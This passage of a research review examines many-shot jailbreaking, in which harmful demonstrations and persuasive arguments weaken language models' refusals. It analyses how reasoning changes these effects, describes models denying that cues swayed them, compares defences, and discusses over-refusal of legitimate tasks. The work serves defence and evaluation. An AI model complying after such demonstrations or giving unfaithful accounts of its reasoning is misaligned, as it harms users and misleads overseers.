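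The map also keeps only two of thousands of dimensions, and the researchers fitted it to prompts without any preceding conversation. A request might move on the map only because it follows a long exchange. Sixteen harmless examples would be a useful control, since Dai and Patel found that harmless examples lowered compliance in Llama 3.1 8B. If they moved the request in the same way, that movement couldn't explain compliance.

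### Is it temporary fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary version of fine-tuning on harmful answers, and base a defence on this idea. Suppose a developer took one small training step on $N$ harmful examples. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ for the step size, the weights would change by $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i$. To a first approximation, the representation $Z(x)$ of a request $x$ would then shift by

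$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta L_i.$$

They argue that reading the same examples in a prompt shifts the representation in the same way, with no change to the weights.

The formula describes what a training step would do, so it can't show that a prompt does the same. For that link, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier theory, including a result that text in a prompt acts like a change in weights. A simplified version is easy to check. Let $a$ be the attention output for the request alone, $\Delta a$ the change that the earlier text causes, and $W$ the weights of the next layer. Then

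$$W(a + \Delta a) = \left(W + \frac{W \Delta a\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\right) a.$$

The left side is the effect of the extra text, and the right side is the effect of changed weights. But the equation holds for any text that changes the attention output, including an argument or meaningless placeholder text, so it isn't evidence that the change resembles training on harmful answers. The new weights also depend on the request, through $a$, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all requests.

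Chen and colleagues call the two processes equivalent, which is too strong because the match is only approximate and assumes small steps. Researchers also dispute whether ordinary language models learn from examples by anything like gradient descent, the method behind fine-tuning. There are proofs that simplified attention can carry out such updates, but they don't show that trained models do.

The first-order formula does not easily explain the drift. It divides by $N$, so if every example pushed in the same direction by the same amount, 16 examples would shift the representation no further than one. Without the division, the shift would grow with $N$, but the approximation would get worse as the shift grew. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but Dai and Patel found that reordering them changed Gemma's compliance by 35 points.

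Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness, which is a better reason to take the comparison between demonstrations and fine-tuning seriously. If demonstrations work like fine-tuning, they should also leave that signal mostly intact while weakening refusal. In this respect, they would resemble the persuasive prompts that the detector flagged in Qwen2.

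Drift doesn't translate directly into compliance, either. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the request had crossed to the harmless side after 16 examples, yet when Chen and colleagues varied the length of the attack, 32 examples got harmful answers only 22% of the time (their main results give 39.5% for 32 examples). Llama 3.1 8B became no more compliant when the number of examples rose from 64 to as many as 256, although it should have if drift had kept accumulating.

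## Does reasoning before answering weaken the pull of examples?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This might protect them better from arguments than from demonstrations, because they can check the reasons in an argument, while a demonstration contains nothing to refute.

If attention heads copy the pattern in the prompt, as the copying view holds, reasoning should weaken the effect of examples somewhat, because it puts many words between the examples and the answer and gives the model a chance to recall its rules. If the model instead infers from the examples what sort of answer fits the text, as the inference view holds, more reasoning could strengthen their effect by making that inference more confident.

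### Seven cues, with and without reasoning

The most direct test comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They made models choose between two options and added a cue that favoured one option or the other. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on and off. Llama 3.3 70B has no reasoning mode, so they told it to think step by step for the reasoning condition.

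In the main task, triage, the model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. Six of the seven cues were single sentences. They stated the user's preference, said that one choice would make the user happy, cited a survey, repeated a vague rumour, said that a thoughtful assistant would favour one group, or, in the role-play cue, told the model that it belonged to one of the groups. The seventh cue was a set of three demonstrations in earlier turns, in which the assistant saved the favoured group even though it was smaller.

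Blandfort and colleagues ran similar tests on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts. One BBQ question, for example, is whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, which the text doesn't specify. The researchers removed the "unknown" option, so the model had to pick one of the two.

Each cue's effect is measured by how far it moved the log odds of the favoured choice. The table shows how the size of this shift changed when reasoning was on.

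| Cue | Triage | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| User's preference, emotional appeal, role-play | 65% smaller on average | 5% to 26% smaller |
| Survey, rumour, appeal to virtue | Smaller | Larger |
| Three demonstrations | 223% larger | 251% larger |

A 223% increase makes the shift a little more than three times as large. If demonstrations raised a choice from 50% to 67% without reasoning, the larger shift would raise it to about 91%. The 223% figure is an average, and models differed widely. In GPT-5.2, the effect of demonstrations on triage grew by only about 40%.

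The first and last rows fit the hypothesis well, but the middle row doesn't. A survey is closer to an argument than a plea is, because it offers some evidence, and reasoning made surveys more effective on BBQ. Reasoning may therefore reduce the effect of social pressure while increasing the effect of anything that looks informative, whether or not it is an example. The experiments by Nguyen, Jiang and Kong are consistent with this, since reasoning also helped models use a reliable description.

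DailyDilemmas gives the hypothesis less support. Demonstrations had weaker effects there than on triage, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the average effect of the cues. The cues named values such as honesty or courage, which did not appear in the options, so the intended pattern may have been harder to spot in the examples.

### Examples as clues to a hidden rule

Blandfort and colleagues read the models' reasoning to explain the results. The models often dismissed social pressure on principle, but treated demonstrations as evidence of a hidden rule they were meant to follow. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason why right-handedness might be worth more. DeepSeek inferred from another set of examples that the task gave priority to the rich.

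Some models inferred the wrong rule. Every triage demonstration saved the smaller group, so the examples fitted "save fewer people" as well as the intended rule, "save women". This mistake is hard to explain as copying a surface pattern, but we would expect it from a model that infers a rule from ambiguous evidence. In other cases, the model called the examples biased in its reasoning and followed them anyway, which fits copying better.

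Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what caused an answer. A cue sometimes strongly affected the answer even though the reasoning never mentioned it. Blandfort and colleagues also asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly shifted choices in the wrong direction, the model identified the cue but denied that it had mattered.

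Following the examples may have been sensible. The triage question asks which option the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B", so three earlier answers are a reasonable guide to what the user wants. A request that the model has learned to refuse is different, because the model has already been trained how to respond. None of the tasks measured whether examples could overcome a refusal.

The study has other limits as a comparison of examples with arguments. The cues were single sentences, not developed arguments, and three worked examples contain much more text. Reasoning was set to low effort. Qwen also often failed to give a valid answer when it reasoned after biased examples, up to 61% of the time when the examples favoured the rich. Blandfort and colleagues discarded those responses. If many were refusals, as most invalid responses in the study were, reasoning sometimes kept Qwen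 from following the examples, and the main measure missed this.

### Arguing with a reasoning model

Reasoning models also seem somewhat better at keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine of them on factual multiple-choice questions in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. After each correct answer, the user sent eight challenges in random order, including a claim of expertise, an insult and a claim that most people disagreed. All the models except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering.

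The differences were fairly small, and reasoning may not have caused them. All nine models also answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o before anyone challenged them, so the differences may come from better knowledge of the material. Li and colleagues did not test the same model with reasoning switched off.

Claiming expertise was the least effective challenge overall. Proposing a particular wrong answer was the most reliable, with the highest or second-highest success rate on every model, even though the user gave no reason or demonstration. Reasoning therefore does not make a model resistant to every unsupported statement, and a specific alternative may be harder to dismiss than general pressure.

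Reasoning doesn't stop persuasion from working on objectionable requests either, since the three models that Meincke and colleagues persuaded in 2026 all reasoned before answering. But the researchers didn't test the models with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from their study how much reasoning helped the models resist.

### Examples that the prompt says to ignore

On arithmetic, more reasoning made examples much less effective. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, mathematics problems with long runs of examples showing wrong answers. In one version, every example gave 42 as the answer. Longer runs misled the models more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning.

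The examples' effect didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the examples multiplied each correct answer by seven, a little reasoning made them more effective, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern. More reasoning then helped it reject the pattern. The models in the Blandfort study reasoned at low effort, so they may have done enough to find the rule in the examples but not enough to reject it. Testing them at higher effort would show whether the effect reverses.

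The prompts also differed, which probably matters more. Zaremba and colleagues put the examples between two markers and told the models to ignore everything between them. In one printed chain of reasoning, the model considered following 22 examples that gave the answer 42. It then cited the instruction to ignore that text, worked out 66 × 53 and answered 3,498. The moral choices came with no such instruction and had no correct answer to work out.

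Each example also included a claim that the user wanted the wrong answer, and some included an argument that this answer was right. The result therefore shows that reasoning can overcome a mixture of examples and argument when a rule excludes both, but it doesn't show which of the two reasoning weakened more.

The evidence on harmful requests is much less clear. Long runs of examples succeeded less than 5% of the time, which left little room for reasoning to lower the rate. On a reworded set of requests, where the rate reached 25%, more reasoning gave no clear benefit. Zaremba and colleagues found that many of the supposed successes were ambiguous. One answer that the grader counted as harmful described how people plagiarize, mostly in general terms.

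Zaremba and colleagues didn't test persuasion separately. Their closest experiments used human testers and an automated attacker, both free to choose their tactics. The forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were about equal. The automated attacker rewrote harmful requests and usually succeeded within a few tries, however much the model reasoned. They attribute this to rewrites that removed the harmful intent, so that answering might no longer break any rule. A good argument could work the same way, because checking a rule more carefully won't help if the argument changes whether the rule seems to apply.

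More reasoning doesn't always help, even where it helps on average. At most settings, the 5% of responses with the most reasoning were more likely to follow the attacker than a typical response, perhaps because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also benefit from more reasoning, but that the benefit reverses if the intermediate steps are exposed to attackers.

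### Repeating earlier mistakes

A model's earlier errors can act as unintended demonstrations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong.

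Without reasoning, models became less accurate at turn 100 as the share of earlier errors rose. The score counted only whether the latest update was correct, so an old mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. Larger models performed better in long conversations, but they were no better at withstanding earlier errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, did worse after one containing errors.

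Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is almost the opposite of the result on moral choices, although both experiments placed misleading answers in earlier assistant turns. Here, however, the models had explicit instructions and could work out the answer without looking at their earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of producing the most likely continuation. Or the protection may come from the chat format, which removes earlier reasoning from the conversation and so encourages the model to treat each turn separately. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that don't reason.

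An ordinary model told to reason step by step still lost accuracy as errors accumulated, and asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The training behind a reasoning model may therefore matter more than the extra text it writes. If so, Llama's step-by-step condition in the moral-choice study tested something different from the built-in reasoning of the other four models.

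*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly models are influenced by their supposed earlier answers and by a user's opinion. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding, spatial reasoning and 56 controversial claims. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Measure | After the assistant's earlier answers | After the user's suggestion |
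|---|---|---|
| Responses that reversed the model's usual stance | 28% | 18% |
| Loss of accuracy in coding | 36% | 45% |
| Loss of accuracy in spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |

The assistant's earlier answers had more influence than the user's suggestion on matters of opinion, but the suggestion did at least as much damage on problems with a correct answer. In the coding test, one suggestion from the user outweighed five wrong answers from the assistant. Repeating a wrong assistant answer can still make up for its weaker influence. In three small open models, performance fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong assistant answer and by 24% to 62% after five. However, these were repeated answers to the same question, whereas harmful demonstrations usually answer different questions.

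Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, though the study didn't compare models with reasoning on and off. On open-ended questions from real users, it normally gave about 49 different responses in 50 tries. It gave 28 after a single suggestion from the user, and about eight after five copies of one earlier answer. GPT-4.1 still gave about 46 after the five copies. Reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from repeating itself when a question has many acceptable answers.

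### When a model has a rule to consult

Reasoning seems to weaken the pull of examples when the model can base its answer on something else, such as an explicit rule or a calculation. When the model has to infer the task, the examples may be its best evidence, and reasoning can strengthen their pull.

GPT-5.2's results on triage fit this explanation loosely. With reasoning on, biased examples moved its choices between left- and right-handed people by about 25 points in either direction, but had little or no effect on choices involving gender or nationality. Without the examples, it had almost no preference in any of these cases. In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.2 objected to deciding by gender alone, so it may have had a firmer principle against deciding by gender than by handedness.

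According to Zaremba and colleagues, reasoning can make a model safer only if the model can separate instructions from other text, a suitable rule exists, and the model has learned that rule and can apply it to unfamiliar cases. More reasoning helped mainly with applying the rule. A safety-trained model faced with harmful demonstrations may have learned the rule against answering but have no rule about how to treat the examples.

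Reasoning may also help least against the kinds of attack that safety training covered least. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation improves robustness more in models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. If safety training rarely included long runs of harmful answers, reasoning might do little to protect a model from them.

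Researchers could run a better test with Dai and Patel's prompts by varying the number of harmful examples at several levels of reasoning in one model, then doing the same with arguments. The model would need to comply often enough for any drop to show. If half of the prompts included a rule about how to treat the examples, the results would show whether reasoning helps by itself or only with that rule.

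## Should safety training target demonstrations?

A model can have a firm rule against answering a harmful question but no rule about the hundred harmful answers that come before it. Developers could teach it one directly, by training it on long runs of harmful answers that end in a refusal. Anil and colleagues tried this in 2024 and concluded that it only delays the failure. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery tried it on a different model and nearly eliminated harmful answers within the range they tested. (Nina Panickssery worked on both studies.)

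### Training that delays the failure

Anil and colleagues first tracked models during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods made harmful answers less probable when the prompt had no examples, which raised the intercept of the power law, but neither reduced the exponent, so extra examples helped an attack as much as before. Reinforcement learning can also change how spread out a model's probabilities are, which might have raised the intercept by itself, but correcting for this removed only a small part of the increase.

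They then built training data aimed at demonstrations. Each prompt had one to ten examples followed by a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations. The target response was always harmless. They trained the model on up to about a billion tokens of this data and tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples.

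Again, harmful answers became less probable at the start of the curve and the exponent hardly changed. Training a smaller version of Claude 2.0 with reinforcement learning on prompts with up to ten examples had the same result. Including demonstrations in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

The tests stopped at about 30 examples, so the claim that this training fails in long enough prompts is extrapolated from the slope. The extrapolation is reasonable because the same researchers had seen power laws hold for hundreds of examples, but they did not show the trained model failing at 256 examples.

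### What a flatter slope is worth

Suppose an attack succeeds once the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer falls to some threshold $T$. If the curve has no floor ($K=0$), then $Cn^{-\alpha}=T$, and the number of examples needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The table uses invented values for $C/T$ and $\alpha$, and assumes that each example takes about 270 tokens.

| Case | $C/T$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed | Approximate tokens |
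|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3 | 0.25 | 81 | 22,000 |
| Training doubles the starting height | 6 | 0.25 | 1,296 | 350,000 |
| Training halves the slope | 3 | 0.125 | 6,561 | 1.8 million |
| Training removes the slope | 3 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

Doubling the starting height helps a lot here, and Anil and colleagues accept that raising it might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But 1,296 examples would fit in a million tokens, which some models could already read in 2024. The researchers also found that combining demonstrations with another known technique made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. If such a technique lowered $C$ by a third in the second row, the attack would need 256 examples instead of 1,296.

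Raising the floor $K$ above the threshold $T$ would also stop the attack permanently, because the curve would never reach $T$. Anil and colleagues found no significant change in $K$ during training.

A flat curve has a weakness too, because the flatter it is, the more the protection depends on where it starts. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $C/T=3$, an attack would need 59,049 examples, or about 16 million tokens. If an argument in the same prompt lowered $C/T$ to 1.2, about six examples would be enough. With no slope at all, the protection would depend entirely on the starting point.

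### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with one pass through about 4,000 examples. Some examples contained 8 to 49 demonstrations of an assistant giving harmful answers, or 8 to 65 of an assistant insulting the user, but ended with the assistant refusing a harmful question or politely answering a harmless one. They trained the model only on that last response, so it wasn't learning to produce the bad ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

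The next table shows how often two other models, used as judges, classified a response as inappropriate. The prompts contained 48 demonstrations, except in the third harmful set, where they contained 28. Ranges show where the judges differed.

| Test set | Before training | Before training, imitation tags | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 44–46% | 1% | 2% |
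| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21–22% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults, same source as the training data | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% |

The training also worked on harmful requests from two sources not used in training. On three of the four sets, adding demonstrations no longer made harmful answers more probable, and on one of those three it made them slightly less probable.

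On the harmful set from the training source, the slope became flatter but stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from it that the trained model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. By that estimate, their training delayed the failure on this set but did not remove it. They kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, so they did not test the estimate. A prompt of 32,000 tokens is feasible, since Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

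The side effects were small. The trained model refused significantly fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it refused harmful ones about as often as before. It did just as well on a test of in-context learning, where it had to work out a rule from up to 64 examples, without instructions. Each example paired 16 ones and zeros with 16 labels, each "even" or "odd". Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

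The one clear drawback was that the judges liked the trained model's replies less at the end of long harmless conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied harmless training data would fix this.

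### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is probably the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations and tested on 48. The first study therefore measured whether the training extends to longer runs of demonstrations, while the second measured whether it works on lengths within the training range, so both results could be true of the same model.

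Ackerman and Panickssery emphasize the training data. Half of their prompts with bad demonstrations put the whole exchange inside the user's message, with imitation tags that varied from prompt to prompt. They report that without these prompts, the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set. Anil and colleagues varied how harmful the examples were, but apparently not how the prompt marked them. Their model might have learned something specific to one layout, although that doesn't explain why its resistance didn't extend from ten examples to 30 in the same layout.

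The models differ as well. Meta had already trained Llama 3 to behave safely after unsafe demonstrations, so the 4,000 additional examples may have reinforced behavior it had already partly learned. Larger Claude models learned faster from examples than smaller ones, so a method that works on an 8-billion-parameter model could be less effective on one many times larger.

Anil and colleagues evaluated their targeted training by measuring the probability that models assigned to fixed harmful answers. A model can assign such an answer a higher probability and still refuse, as Kim and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B. The trained Claude models might therefore have refused when given 30 examples, even though the harmful answers became more probable as examples were added.

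One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train copies of the same model on sequences of up to 10, 50 and 250 demonstrations, then test every copy on a sequence of 1,000. If each copy began to fail soon after the longest sequence in its training, developers would have to train at the full length of the context window. If the failure rate of the copies trained on longer sequences stayed flat far beyond their training length, a few thousand examples might be enough.

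Until someone does this, the case for including demonstrations in safety training seems better than the case against. The training takes few resources, it worked at the lengths it covered, and even the pessimistic study found that it made short attacks harder. But relying on it at untested lengths would be a mistake.

### Changing the prompt instead

A company that hosts a model can also change the prompt before the model processes it. The simplest change, stripping role tags from user text, stopped nearly all the harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B but only some of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this worked partly because a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar tags. Larger models may not, and unusual labels made demonstrations more effective on Claude 2.0. Stripping tags also doesn't protect a model that people download and run themselves.

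Another option is to counter harmful demonstrations with safe ones. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested safe demonstrations on older chatbots that tended to produce toxic replies. For each conversation, they added examples to the prompt of similar conversations in which somebody had responded well. The chatbots gave more safe replies when shown more examples, and similar examples generally helped more than random ones. When people compared replies from a 30-billion-parameter model with and without ten such examples, they judged the reply with examples more socially responsible 71% of the time and the reply without them more socially responsible 9% of the time. The rest were ties.

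*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced in-context defence, which puts examples of refusals in front of the user's prompt. But when Anil and colleagues tested it, 20 refusals barely weakened a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations. They note that a defender could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but consider this impractical.

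The position of examples in a prompt may matter more than their number. Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example, a harmful request with a refusal, after the user's final request. With 32 harmful demonstrations, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 63.5% without the added example, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen and colleagues derive the method from their account of representation drift, but a model that gives most weight to recent text would show the same pattern. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples also work best when they come last.

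| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The reported side effects are small. On two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. Llama's average over seven benchmarks of general ability and long-context work fell from 33.9 to 33.6. These scores suggest that the models rarely responded to the refusal example instead of the user's request.

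In the same tests, MUSE, which trains models for safety over many turns, left the attack success rate on Llama at 25.0% and raised refusal rates on harmless requests to 28.0% and 17.0%. This is weak evidence against training on demonstrations, because MUSE targets harmful conversations in general rather than long runs of examples.

SafeEnd's exact figures should be treated with some caution. The text gives the average attack success rate against Llama with the defence as 2.8%, but the values in the table average 2.3%. The 63.5% figure is given for 32 demonstrations in one place and as the peak, reached at 64, in another. SafeEnd also cut the success rate of two other attacks, in which an adversary works towards a harmful request over several turns, from as high as 100% to exactly 0% in all 16 tests. A result that clean needs replication by another team. Because the defence uses a fixed example,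 attackers could also learn what it is and plan around it.

A developer could instead use a classifier to screen prompts. In Anthropic's summary of their work, Anil and colleagues report more success with classifying and modifying prompts than with fine-tuning. But the figure they give comes from the written warning that protected Claude 2.0, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier would work. Chen and colleagues tested a simple filter for improbable text, which lowered the attack success rate on Llama only to 56.5%, presumably because demonstrations are mostly fluent prose.

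### Training a model to reason about harm

Safety training that targets demonstrations prepares a model for one kind of prompt. Training the model to consider harm regardless of the prompt's form is more general and might also cover arguments.

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to begin with a safety analysis that fits the difficulty of the request, so a request wrapped in role-play or code gets a longer analysis than a plain one. They first teach the format with supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, a judge then gives the analysis 1 point if it suits the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. The final answer earns another point if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and loses a point otherwise.

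After training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests fell from 62.3% to 7.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. But the model also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, down from 99.2% to 90.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.0% to 60.3%.

The method rests partly on an observation about a smaller Qwen3 model. When that model refused a plainly worded harmful request, it spent 36.8% of its reasoning on safety, compared with 17.6% when it complied. Wei and colleagues conclude that more safety reasoning protects a model, but a model could also write more about safety because it is about to refuse. The improvement after training is better evidence, though the reward for the analysis accounts for only part of it. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, supervised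 fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate from 70.9% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 22.3% when only the final answer was rewarded, and to 15.8% when the analysis was rewarded as well.

Wang and colleagues keep 107 safety rules in a document outside the model and train the model to decide when to look one up. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's average safety score rose from 66% to 99%, while its average refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 6%.

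That average includes a drop in the refusal rate from 20% to 6% on OR-Bench, the benchmark whose larger companion set supplied the harmless training requests. The rate rose on the other four benchmarks, for example from 3.2% to 7.6% on XSTest. The model that judged safety in the final tests had also supplied the reward during training, so the safety score may partly reflect learning to score well with that judge.

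None of the main benchmarks in these two studies consists of long runs of demonstrations, and there is little reason to assume the gains carry over to them. In the moral-choice experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning made examples more influential. A model trained to analyse the user's request might analyse it well and still treat a hundred earlier answers as a sign of what is expected. Adding long runs of demonstrations to either study's training data would be easy, and would test whether reasoning about harm and practice with demonstrations work better together than either alone.

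### Training on reasons for refusing

The wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for not being able to help, and the explanation that follows. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples whose refusals had both parts or only one.

| Training responses (Llama 3.1 8B) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
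|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Each cell gives the results on two benchmarks. A model trained on complete refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Both models refused to help blow up a house and explained why.

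The stock opening seems to give the model a shortcut, in which a risky-looking word triggers a fixed phrase. When Kim and Kim attached the statement only to training requests that mentioned money, the share of harmless money questions the model answered fell from 60% to 36%. Even a friendly opening had some of this effect. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests.

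Training on demonstrations could create a similar shortcut. If every long run of examples in the training data ends in the same apology, a model might learn to apologize after any long run. Recoveries that explain what is wrong with the particular request would give it something better to learn. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model whose refusals were more specific than the original model's, and on one harmful set the judges preferred them by about 70% to 11–15%. Nobody has tested whether this specificity helped the model tell attacks from ordinary examples.

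Kim and Kim also tested the idea without training, by putting two safety examples among five demonstrations in the prompt. Examples that gave only reasons again led to fewer mistaken refusals than examples that gave complete refusals. With reasons alone, the base Llama model answered 81% and 84% of the harmless requests, compared with 52% and 65% with complete refusals, but it also answered slightly more harmful ones. Researchers could test the same change in the single example that a defence like SafeEnd uses.

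### The cost to legitimate examples

Anil and colleagues warn that if harmful demonstrations work through the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to block them without damaging that learning. Ackerman and Panickssery ran into this problem when they added directions representing the user or the assistant to a model's activations. The change was either too weak to stop the demonstrations or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Fine-tuning did better, since it preserved performance on the even-and-odd task.

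But that task doesn't resemble an attack. The hard cases are legitimate prompts whose examples contain harmful text, such as a moderator's labelled samples of abuse. Anil and colleagues used a prompt of this kind to score their experiments. They gave Claude 2.0 about 12 labelled examples of responses that either refused or were potentially harmful, and it classified new responses with about 98% accuracy. A model that treats every series of unsafe questions and answers as an attack could refuse to classify those responses.

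Benchmarks of mistaken refusals would miss this because they mostly consist of single requests. SafeEnd's tests of general ability would also miss it, because few of them depend on learning a new task from examples.

Filters have a cruder version of the same problem, because a prompt with two hundred customer questions and model replies looks much like an attack unless the filter checks the content. Refusing all such prompts, or shortening the context window, would stop the attack but take away one of the main benefits of a long window. Preventing outside developers from writing assistant messages would have the same effects. Chat apps already prevent their users from doing this, as Anil and colleagues point out, but developers use assistant messages to give the model ordinary examples.

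### Arguments after the curve is flat

A developer who stops success rates from rising as demonstrations are added has not shown that the model resists arguments. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test arguments, and Nguyen and colleagues found that persuasion succeeded more often than twenty demonstrations on all three models they compared. Four thousand training examples are too few to crowd out other safety data. The main danger is that people may read a reported fall in success rates for demonstrations, say from 40% to 2%, as progress against attempts to get round safety training in general.

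Arguments can also undo the training on demonstrations, as in the calculation for a nearly flat curve. That calculation used invented numbers, but the effect follows from the formula whenever an argument makes the harmful answer more probable before the examples have any effect.

Some prompts are not covered by either kind of training. In the studies by Meincke and colleagues, models complied far more often after granting an easier request, such as one about making vanillin. Because that first answer was acceptable, training a model to recover from bad answers gives it no practice with such prompts.

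Prompt filters may also be weaker against arguments. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen2. Training a model to reason about harm seems more promising, because RAPO and the rule-lookup system both did well on WildJailbreak, some of whose tactics are appeals. Developers would need to report the results for appeals separately to show that this training works against them.

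### What a developer should measure

The basic test measures how the model responds as the number of demonstrations increases from zero to as many as fit in the context window, well beyond the longest run used in training. Developers should measure both the negative log-likelihood of fixed answers, which reveals small changes early, and judged responses, which show whether the model complies. The prompts should vary in topic, role tags and answer layout. To see what the training changed, developers need to run the same test on a copy of the model that didn't receive it.

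The number of tests matters more as failures become rarer. Ackerman and Panickssery used 100 prompts per test set and took only the model's most likely response to each. If a model failed 3% of the time, 100 tests would show no failures about one time in twenty. Developers should therefore sample many responses to each prompt and report the number of attempts.

Tests of arguments need to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts as tests of demonstrations. The most informative test would combine the two, using 0, 8, 64 and 512 demonstrations, each with and without an argument. This would show whether adding an argument sharply reduces the number of demonstrations an attack needs, which separate tests can't show.

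Tests of ordinary use should include harmless tasks that the model can learn only from examples, legitimate tasks whose examples contain harmful text, and a harmless question after a long run of harmful answers. The model should answer that question normally and politely. If it refuses, it has learned to react to the run of examples regardless of what the user asks.
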